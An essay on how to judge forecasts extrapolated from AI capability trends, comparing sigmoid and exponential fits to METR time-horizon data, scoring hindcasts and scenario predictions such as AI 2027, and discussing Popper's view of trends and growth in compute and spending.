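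On an ordinary chart, the two shapes are even harder to tell apart. The logistic curve 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) reaches its midpoint at x = 0, and up to that point the exponential 0.51 × e^(0.69x) differs from it by no more than 2% of the logistic curve's ceiling.

The ceiling, L, is the hardest part to estimate because any value far above the data gives nearly the same curve through the data. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic, since small differences in data from only the left side of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes". It also calls the logistic a poor fit because growth hasn't slowed, but a logistic with a very high ceiling fits as well as the exponential does.

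Statisticians find the same problem outside AI. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) warns that a fit to data from before the inflection point may fail completely or have very wide margins of error, and that a few points spread along the whole curve are more useful than many at one end. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that forecasts tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. Typical fits also put the inflection point close to the present, whenever they are made.

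Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard methods also tend to put the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist when 30% of the curve is already visible. Correcting for it raised the forecasts for solar power and electric cars. Wagenvoort got much better, well-calibrated forecasts by learning the common shape of 120 historical growth curves. Even so, the 90% interval for world solar output in 2050 ran from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold range. Nobody has a similar collection of completed AI capability curves to learn from.

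### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models from METR's data. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. METR had said that such fits put the inflection point far in the future.

The figures in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) made a bend look plausible. On the old task set, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, GPT-5 had 138 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 173 in November. The horizon rose by 44 minutes and then by 35, whereas exponential growth would have made the second increase larger. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best models of that summer had horizons of around 100 minutes, so the fit implied that horizons would level off at roughly 200 minutes.

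Ge, Bastani and Bastani also built a model that multiplies two parts, base ability and reasoning ability, each following its own sigmoid. The estimated inflection point for base ability was 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The estimated inflection point for reasoning ability was 6 June 2026, which was then still in the future. The model's forecast is much the same as METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

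That levelling off comes from the model, not the data. The model multiplies two curves that each have a ceiling, so the result has a ceiling whatever the data points look like. The three researchers acknowledged that their model assumes a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives. They also proved a theorem about the bend, but the theorem assumes the model, so it can't show that the model describes AI.

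Their main evidence was a table of errors, in which the sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential had one of 340. The exponential's typical miss was therefore about three and a half times as large. They presented this as a sign that exponential forecasts are fragile and said they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. The version for ICML, a machine learning conference, keeps that aim in its abstract but has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile would support saying that we can't tell which curve is right, but it doesn't support the title.

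### What a fair comparison needs

The two curves first need to be fitted using the same error measure. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, while the sigmoid was fitted to minimise squared error in the raw horizon, the measure used in the table. Suppose a curve predicts half the true horizon for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose true horizons are 5.4 and 173 minutes. The two errors are equal on a logarithmic scale, but on the raw scale the second squared error is about 1,000 times the first. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determined which curve had the smaller error, and METR's line wasn't fitted to minimise that error. A sigmoid fitted to raw horizons should be compared with an exponential fitted to raw horizons, whose error can't be larger than that of METR's line and is probably much smaller.

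The second requirement is a penalty for extra parameters, since a more flexible curve almost always fits old data better. An exponential has two adjustable numbers and a logistic has three. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a common penalty. For least-squares fits to n points with k parameters, it is

AIC = n × ln(mean squared error) + 2k

and the curve with the lower value wins. With 15 points, errors of 27 and 340 give the sigmoid an advantage of 38, and one extra parameter costs it 2. A penalty alone would not have rescued the exponential, so the choice of scale was the more serious fault.

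AIC ranks only the curves that researchers choose to compare. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used it to choose among a straight line, a logistic and a Gompertz curve (a lopsided sigmoid) for the best scores on several AI benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a logistic with a ceiling of 94% ranked best. On HumanEval, a programming test, a Gompertz curve ranked best, but its ceiling was 104%, which no model can reach. A sigmoid is at least the right type of curve for these scores, because they can't exceed 100%. That reason doesn't apply to time horizons, which have no built-in limit.

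The third requirement is held-out points, which for a forecast must come later than the points used to fit the curve. Many tests described as held-out leave out something else. Nguyen and Fithian left out families of tasks, which checks the horizons but not the trend through them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closest to what a forecaster needs. Epoch fitted eight curves to the models released before a cutoff, measured the errors on later models, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the test. Its main score was the error over the following six months. None of the eight curves levels off, so the comparison doesn't test sigmoids.

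Ge, Bastani and Bastani listed all three problems as limitations. They called the comparison of errors unfair and said they had too little data for a held-out test.

### What the next models did to the sigmoid

The 15 models did not include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had already added to its chart in December 2025 with a horizon of 289 minutes. That is above the implied ceiling, but the confidence interval for that estimate started at 110 minutes, so this point alone could not rule out the curve.

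*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, says that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". The releases couldn't debunk it until someone measured the models, and METR published its figures on 20 February. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The lower end of the interval, five hours, is well above 200 minutes, as is METR's estimate of about seven hours without the public tasks.

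The 12-hour time horizon estimated for Opus 4.6 refutes the sigmoid that bends in June 2025 and levels off at around 200 minutes. It also counts against METR's long-run exponential. A horizon of one hour in early 2025, doubling every seven months, would reach a little over three hours a year later, which is also below the interval for Opus 4.6. The sigmoid's critics were right that growth hadn't slowed, but the seven-month trend also gave too low a prediction.

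The two-part model is harder to judge. It only parts from METR's exponential in July 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart ended with Claude Mythos in May. The series to which the model was fitted therefore stops just before the test. Other evidence is unfavourable to a bend in mid-2026. METR's November report found that Anthropic was speeding up, and Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its finding of no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.)

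None of this shows that a plateau won't come. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post against the sigmoid argument, accepts that one eventually will, and gives the example of airspeed records, which climbed through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. The post disputes predictions of when the plateau will come. Official forecasters predicted year after year that solar installations were about to level off, and the United Nations did the same for falling birth rates. Both had the right family of curve but kept placing the bend at the present, the habit that *Sigmoids behaving badly* describes.

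### Four curves that fit equally well

The critics who fitted a sigmoid and the people who mocked them both treated the data as able to pick a winner. A Bayesian reanalysis from early 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, suggests that it can't. It models every pass and failure in METR's data at once, gives each task its own difficulty, and lets ability follow one of four paths over time:

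- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon
- a quadratic, which means superexponential growth
- a power law, which can bend either way
- a saturating curve, which levels off

The four curves predict results left out of the fit almost equally well. This test leaves out one result at a time rather than all the later models, so it measures how well a curve describes the past. With the straight line, horizons double every 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The true uncertainty is wider, because the interval assumes the line is right and the reanalysis treats METR's human times as exact.

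The forecasts differ much more than the fits do. Forecasters have used the second threshold in the table, 125 years of work, for an AI able to replace human programmers.

| Path of ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
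| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight-line date for one month is about a year later than the date METR's similar doubling time gives for 167 hours, probably because the reanalysis counts a month as 720 hours of clock time. The differences between rows don't depend on how a month is counted. Each row's interval leaves out uncertainty about which row to use. For the 125-year threshold, the gap between the first and third rows is about as wide as the first row's whole interval.

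A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the curved paths probably wouldn't fit the early years well. The researcher guessed that the straight line and a power law that bends slightly upwards would fit the whole period best. The reanalysis then added the older models. The scores of the four paths ended up closer together than before, but a single smooth curve did not fit well around a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For a fifth path, in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, the data did not move the estimated date from where the starting assumption had put it. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* that rely on superexponential growth therefore have to justify the curve with something other than these points.

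### Whether to extrapolate from the 2024 change of slope

Because METR's trend has a kink, the choice of starting year is part of the model. A forecaster who picks one of METR's three doubling times, which range from 196 days for the whole series to 89 days from 2024 on, has picked a curve. That choice is rarely neutral, since people usually decide where to put the break after looking at the chart.

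METR's intervals reflect how little data the shorter windows contain. On the new task set, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which ends just below the long-run interval of 162 to 223 days. On the old task set, it was 129 to 211 days, which overlaps heavily with the long-run interval. METR gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

The best evidence for a real change comes from Epoch AI's contest. On three of its four measures, including METR's horizons, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This break is tied to a cause, which makes it more credible than one at a date chosen by eye. The result held across four ways of preparing the data. But several accelerating curves forecast almost as well, so Epoch doesn't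 commit to a growth rate. On the fourth measure, built from WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best. Epoch notes that the three measures with a speed-up concentrate on programming and maths, which companies can train on most easily because a program can check the answers.

According to two objections, the tests produced the bend. Lewis argues that the mix of benchmarks changed as reasoning models arrived, an objection that applies to both METR's and Epoch's indices. The other objection rests on the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where small gains in ability add a lot to the horizon. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so later models were crossing this stretch, and their horizons would have risen sharply even if ability had risen steadily.

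The flat stretch may have exaggerated the change in 2024, but it can't explain the pace since, because growth didn't slow once models passed 30 minutes. In the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the longest horizon doubled about 3.6 times, or once every 3.4 months. If we use the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 instead of the central estimate, it doubled once every five months.

Others accept that the pace has changed but doubt that it will last. The post *METR Time Horizons* put the new pace at one doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year, but attributed it to a temporary boost from companies spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. That spending started small, so it could grow very fast until it became a large share of the total. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 and a return to doubling every seven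 months.

Commenters thought the slowdown had already begun, because 80% horizons had returned to their older slope while 50% horizons grew faster. This is weak evidence, because METR doesn't measure the two horizons independently, and the fitting mistake it corrected in March had widened the gap between them. By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in Anthropic's results, though Zvi points out that this depends on which models are included in the fit. With public models alone, the data could still be read as one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times.

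So the change of slope in programming and maths is clear enough that the seven-month doubling time can't be the only forecast, but it is measured too imprecisely to settle on a doubling time of 89 days instead. The window contains so few models that one more release could change the 89-day figure a lot.

### Show the rival curves

An argument that extends one curve should be accepted only if it also shows the other curves that fit about as well, when their forecasts diverge, and the range of dates they give. Those curves should include at least one that levels off, one that speeds up, and the same curve fitted from a different starting year.

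If the curves still agree when the quantity reaches the threshold, the forecaster can use any of them. If they diverge before then, the predicted date comes from the forecaster's choice of curve rather than from the data. In forecasts for the next few months, the curves usually still agree. The two-part model and METR's exponential, for example, agreed for five months, although new AI models quickly overtook both.

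A claim that horizons will reach one month in September 2028 fails this check under the Bayesian reanalysis. The data support a date between March 2027 and May 2029 if growth doesn't slow, but horizons may never reach one month if it does. This range is not a probability distribution, because the fits don't favor one curve over another. Giving a single probability requires some other reason to prefer one curve.

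## Test the forecast on data it was not fitted to

When several curves fit the past equally well, only later data can distinguish between them. One new AI model was enough to rule out the sigmoid that levelled off at about 200 minutes. A forecaster who plans such a test in advance also learns the size and direction of the error, and whether a cruder method would have done better.

### How to set up the test

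The forecaster starts by writing down a forecast, a range around it and the measurement it will be checked against. The choice of measurement matters because organisations revise theirs. METR gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 138 minutes on its old task set and 214 minutes on its new one, so a forecast of 180 minutes for that model would be too high on the old set and too low on the new one.

The forecast then needs a baseline for comparison, preferably a crude one such as "no change" or "the same growth as last year". Without a baseline, a small error may only mean that the outcome was easy to predict.

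A forecaster can test a method by waiting for new data or by running a hindcast, which applies the method only to data up to some past date and compares its forecast with what happened next. A hindcast gives a result immediately, but the forecaster already knows the outcome and may end up favouring a method that fits it. Using one fixed method on many data series, from every possible starting year, leaves much less room for this.

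For a quantity that grows exponentially, the natural score is the error in doublings:

error = log₂(actual value ÷ forecast value)

If the actual horizon is four hours, forecasts of two hours and eight hours are each off by one doubling. Multiplying the error in doublings by the doubling time gives roughly how far off the forecast date is.

The range needs a separate score. Forecasters are calibrated if about 80% of outcomes land inside their 80% ranges, about half inside their 50% ranges, and so on. Checking this takes many forecasts, because someone whose "80%" ranges contain only 60% of outcomes still has about a one in six chance that at least eight of ten outcomes will land inside them.

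### A hindcast of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well a version of Moore's law would have predicted the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and milk. Starting from a past year, they averaged the previous five annual changes in the logarithm of the cost and used that average to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this from each following year and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the real costs.

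The 6,391 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data. Long series also supply many more forecasts than short ones. Without the 20-year limit, American milk, with 79 years of prices, accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 possible forecasts. To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond generated thousands of artificial data sets of the same shape, in which their model was true by construction, and checked whether the real errors were similar in size to the artificial ones. They also tried weighting every technology equally, which made no qualitative difference.

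Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the log of the cost moves by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shock is permanent, so next year's change starts from wherever this year ended. METR's regression treats the points as scattered around a fixed line, to which the series returns after a good or bad year. The random walk forecast these technologies better on average, especially at short range. It also implies that errors pile up. Leaving aside a correction for small samples, the typical error is

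K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimated slope. The τ inside the root comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the slope wrongly, and it overtakes the shocks once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of changes | With 16 years of changes |
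|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × K | 1.0 × K |
| 5 | 3.2 × K | 2.6 × K |
| 10 | 5.5 × K | 4.0 × K |
| 20 | 10 × K | 6.7 × K |

The real errors grew the further ahead the forecasts went, much as the formula predicts, but they were about 1.4 times as large. Good years tended to follow good years, which the simple version of the model ignores. Once Farmer and Lafond added one parameter for this, with the same value for every technology, the model matched the errors at nearly every distance up to 20 years. Very large errors were no more common than the model implies. Trends sometimes broke, but not badly or often enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts also improved as the method used more history, up to 16 years, the longest window in the main test.

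Farmer and Lafond then applied the method to solar panels, whose cost per watt had fallen about 10% a year to $0.82 in 2013. Their formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.18. It also gives about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. That is a usable estimate, based on 33 years of solar prices and the errors the same method made on dozens of other technologies.

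The study may make extrapolation look a little more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which to drop. AI trends have a similar problem, since charts become famous after the line has gone up for a while. There was also some evidence that technologies improved more slowly than forecast at horizons of 12 years or more, though few of the series are long enough to show it.

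The method's record is for costs, and that record doesn't automatically carry over to other things that grow. In the same paper, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend in solar energy use, warning that production probably strays further from an exponential than costs do. On that trend, solar would provide 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Solar supplied roughly 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy consumption, so the forecast will be far too high. The expert forecasts they compared it with looked too cautious, with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency putting solar panels at 16% of electricity in 2050.

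A second extrapolation that agrees with the first may add little support to a forecast, because both can be wrong in the same way. The main alternative to Moore's law for costs is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws on historical data and found that in the vast majority of cases their forecasts erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

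### Extrapolation against expert judgement

Philip Tetlock's study of expert predictions found that the experts did no better than chance. It also scored some mechanical rules on the same questions. Rules that assumed the recent trend in each case would continue did better than the experts, and formal statistical models did better still. Most of the questions were about politics and economics over a few years, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on experts than for trusting any particular curve.

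Evidence from technology supports the same conclusion. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a study of energy costs, cites work by Meng and colleagues in which projections from cost curves were more accurate than experts' estimates. It also describes a better way to use experts, in which Sievert and colleagues asked them how complex a technology's design was and how much it had to be customised for each site, then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies of that type. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs.

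Researchers who favour extrapolation still advise against extending a trend at its full growth rate. J. Scott Armstrong, who spent decades collecting evidence on which forecasting methods work, recommended damping, which means shrinking the growth rate a little in each future period, and by more when the series is erratic or the forecast extends further ahead than the data goes back. Damping makes a large difference to AI dates. If a one-hour horizon in early 2025 doubles once in the first seven months, and each later seven-month period brings 90% as many doublings as the one before, the horizon reaches 167 hours in the second half of 2032 and never passes about 1,000 hours. Without damping, it reaches 167 hours in mid-2029.

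A damped forecast, which assumes that a trend will gradually flatten, is a good comparison for any AI trend because this caution has served forecasters well in other fields. Over the past two years, however, it would have been less accurate than extending the trend unchanged.

### METR's forecast after nine months

Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months in March 2025. In January 2026 one of them wrote for METR that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since. At a seven-month doubling time, they would have grown about 2.4-fold. Sixfold growth implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

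Here is that result scored against two rivals. The four-month rate comes from the 2025 paper, which noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. That estimate was speculative because it was based on six models.

| Forecast for nine months | Predicted growth | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 2.6 doublings too low |
| Doubling every 7 months | 2.4 times | 1.3 doublings too low |
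| Doubling every 4 months | 4.8 times | 0.3 doublings too low |

The horizon kept growing, as forecast, but at about twice the predicted rate. The long-run trend had half the error of assuming no change, and the recent trend had a smaller error than either. For the 53 technologies, by contrast, longer histories gave better forecasts. One comparison over nine months can't establish that short windows are better for AI, but it is enough reason not to treat the seven-month figure as the cautious default.

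Measurement noise doesn't explain why growth outpaced the seven-month forecast. On METR's new task set, the horizon is 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nine months later. That is a 5.3-fold increase, compared with 5.2-fold on the old set. Even the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.5, 170 minutes, is 2.8 times the central estimate for Sonnet.

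The miss of 1.3 doublings was ordinary by a rough standard based on the record of other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger yearly shocks. Extending their two fits of that relationship beyond the fastest technology in their data (DNA sequencing) would give a trend like METR's yearly shocks of 0.8 to 1.3 doublings. With six years of history, the formula then gives a typical error of 0.8 to 1.2 doublings after nine months. METR's published interval for the doubling time, 171 to 249 days, allowed for growth of only 2.1 to 3.0 times over the nine months. That kind of interval describes how precisely the data determine the slope of a line, and doesn't account for later changes in the slope.

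The same calculation gives larger errors for longer forecasts. By mid-2029, when the seven-month trend reaches 167 hours, the typical error would be 2.3 to 3.6 doublings, or 16 to 25 months in either direction, and about a third of outcomes should fall outside that range. The calculation is based on technology costs rather than AI time horizons, and the relationship may not hold for a trend this fast. But a forecaster who quotes a much narrower range should explain why AI is more predictable than the technologies in the hindcast.

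METR's author judged the paper more favorably. In a January post, he or she assessed it by the long-run slope and the date that slope implies for a one-month horizon, 2030, and wrote that it "did well here". Refitting the whole series still gives a doubling time of 196 days. But the refit includes the new models and dilutes them with seven years of data, so it can't test a forecast made without them. The miss also affects the date. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Even if growth had dropped back to one doubling every seven months that day, the horizon would reach one month (167 hours) in spring 2028, about a year earlier than on the original line.

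Other forecasts missed in the opposite direction. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes what had seemed a reasonably strong case for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 arrived that month with a horizon of a little over two hours, 1.8 doublings short. Greenblatt concluded that horizons were doubling about every 135 days, only somewhat faster than before. According to Zvi, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up AI progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. That forecast was too slow, as METR's researchers at Anthropic found overall progress running at about twice its old rate.

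### Scenarios and surveys, and who graded them

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is unusual in containing numbers specific enough to grade. It describes AI that automates programming and then improves itself to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated a pace multiplier for each of 15 quantitative predictions, where 1 means that real progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

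Their headline figure of about 65% depends on how they weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on pace, so they averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58–66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They reasonably argue that computing power is less informative than direct signs of ability. But they explained this choice alongside the results, and a rule fixed beforehand would have been more convincing, even though the choice made their scenario look worse.

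The individual grades vary a lot:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months behind the scenario.
- METR's 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

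The authors also marked most of their qualitative predictions as on pace. Some of these were easy, including one that they admit was already true when they published. They count others as misses. For example, they had imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap looked more like zero to two months.

They then used the 65% to move the date, dividing the time since publication by 0.65. The scenario's takeoff, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, originally ran from about 21 to 33 months after April 2025. The adjustment moves it to 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. With the 84% median, takeoff would begin around May 2027, so the choice of average for the 15 numbers shifts the start by seven months. They preferred a later range, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

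*AI 2027* forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The early-2026 grading put this quantity behind schedule, but by November 2026 Zvi called METR's finding at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is loose because METR attributed most, but not all, of the doubled pace to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that much of the evidence withheld from readers had several plausible interpretations. At the time of the grading, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2029 for full coding automation. But he has since said "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones.

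*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, responds to such reversals by saying that what matters is what happens next, not past predictive failures. That is right for someone deciding what to prepare for, but past failures are most of the evidence about how much confidence to place in the next date. When the same group's forecast moves by two years in each direction within two years, a range of a few months around the latest date is too narrow.

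#### The 2025 survey

A survey by the AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public, used a better procedure. Its 421 forecasters answered fixed questions about the end of 2025, and the organisers published their reasoning for each resolution. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters were junior, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

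| Question | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
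| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the benchmarks, the "no change" forecast lost every time and the median forecaster did well. But some of the survey's starting values were out of date. OpenAI's o3 had already raised the record to 71.7% on SWE-bench and 24% on FrontierMath, and the organisers didn't update the reference figures until weeks after the survey opened, so people were forecasting from different starting points.

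The forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. The revenue forecast was nearly one doubling too low, partly because its starting figure was several months out of date. But many respondents also expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, and it grew about 4.8-fold. The forecast of 2% for public concern was 1.7 doublings too high. Assuming no change would have been closer, at about half a doubling too low.

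Cotra, who came third of the 421, forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026 and raised that to more than 100 hours within seven weeks. The original forecast had a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. If that range follows a bell curve on the log scale, it gave 100 hours or more a probability of about 1%. Part of the evidence for the revision was METR's own list of software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 out of 19 at least once. Cotra was judging the original forecast ten months early, against a new guess rather than an outcome. METR's task set at the time was unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not have provided a better test.

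### What a good year shows about a claim years ahead

The survey suggests that a good short-run record may be weak support for a long-run view. Epoch AI split the forecasters into those who expected machines to be better than people at everything by 2030 and those who expected this later. The first group forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but the two groups scored about equally well, with the second slightly ahead by a margin that could be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little evidence about which view was right, though the two views imply very different plans.

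Correct benchmark forecasts may not show whose date for advanced AI is right, for two reasons. First, people with different dates often agree about the benchmarks. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that advanced AI is decades away. They disagree mostly about what a high score means for replacing workers, and correct forecasts of the scores can't settle that. Second, rival curves usually give similar forecasts over a short period.

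A record therefore supports forecasts about as far ahead as the ones it contains. If someone's one-year forecasts have held up, that is some reason to trust their forecast for next year. For a claim about 2031, the reader should ask how large the errors were on five-year forecasts. METR's series is too short to show this, because a five-year hindcast would have to start from the two or three models measured by 2021. The forecaster has to use an error range from older technologies, as in the solar example, and accept that it will be wide.

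Claims of catastrophe are harder still to test. Even if horizons had grown exactly 2.4-fold, that growth would not have tested the claim that an AI with a one-month horizon could threaten society.

Some forecasts are about the harm itself, but their outcomes provide little information. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, speaking personally, said in November 2026 there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow, Mother Jones reports. Suppose that means 10%, and a sceptic says 0.1%. If neither has happened by the end of May 2027, Christiano's view gave that outcome a probability of 90% and the sceptic's gave it 99.9%. A reader who started at 50% on each view should then put Christiano's at 47%, which is too small a change to show that he was wrong.

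Some forecasters predict measures that fall between benchmark scores and actual harm. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance of a move from "medium" to "high", which then happened. Epoch AI thinks many respondents underestimated how much models would help people without expertise. The rating is closer to harm than a maths score is, but it is still a company's judgement of what a model could do, not a count of attempts or injuries. The company can also change the scale. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, so the survey's question about it was never resolved.

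## Ask why the trend should continue

Most of the dates that people predict from AI trends are further ahead than their forecasting records cover, so they need a reason to expect the trend to last. Some forecasters argue that the things driving progress, such as spending and chips, can keep growing. Others admit that they don't know what drives progress and rely on a general rule about how long things last.

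### Popper on laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws that let us foresee its course, the philosopher Karl Popper explained why a trend needs a reason to continue. A scientific law is universal, so the same conditions always produce the same result. A trend is a fact about one stretch of history, and it can stop or reverse when the particular conditions it depends on change (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*).

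Popper gives the example of a thread that breaks. To explain why it broke, we need a law (thread of this kind can't hold more than a pound) and a condition (someone hung two pounds on it). We can't predict from the law alone whether this thread will break. Astronomers can predict eclipses because they know the laws and because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions. Popper thought modern society was neither isolated nor repetitive.

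Popper accepted that trends exist and that watching them can be useful. He objected to people who treat a trend as if it had no conditions. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, which reprints long passages from his book, includes his example of Marx's claim that the means of production tend to accumulate. Popper replied that we should hardly expect this to continue in a population that was shrinking fast. He advised people to keep trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear. He added that these conditions may themselves be trends. In the case of AI, they usually are.

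Jordan argued in *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963) that a correct prediction derived from a law supports that law, while a correct extrapolation of a trend shows only that the trend continued. A demographer who assumes that the causes of birth and death are constant may forecast well for a few years, but the causes left out matter more as the forecast gets longer.

In a hindcast of 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond forecast costs from past changes alone and could say roughly how wrong they would be. This counts against Popper's view that trends can't support predictions at all. But Farmer and Lafond could learn from the records of dozens of other technologies. Nobody has comparable records for AI capabilities, so it matters more there to name the conditions a trend depends on.

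### How long the inputs can grow

The conditions usually proposed are these inputs to AI development: money, chips, energy, data and research effort. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that the main inputs can keep growing at about their recent rates until 2030. The computing power used to train leading models ("training compute") had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continued, models in 2030 would be trained with 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest of 2025, on clusters of chips costing about $200 billion. Epoch thought that public text might run out before 2027, but that developers could make up for it with images, video and data generated by AI. It also listed what could break the trend, as Popper recommended. Investors could lose confidence, governments could regulate tightly, or chips and power could run short.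 AI could also speed progress up by taking over much of the research.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so the two together explain roughly all of the growth. If spending levelled off and chips kept improving, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months. The compute trend therefore depends on spending continuing to grow, which it will do only as long as investors expect it to pay off.

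The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The 2023 figure reflects a surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Epoch found no statistically significant sign of further slowing since 2024.

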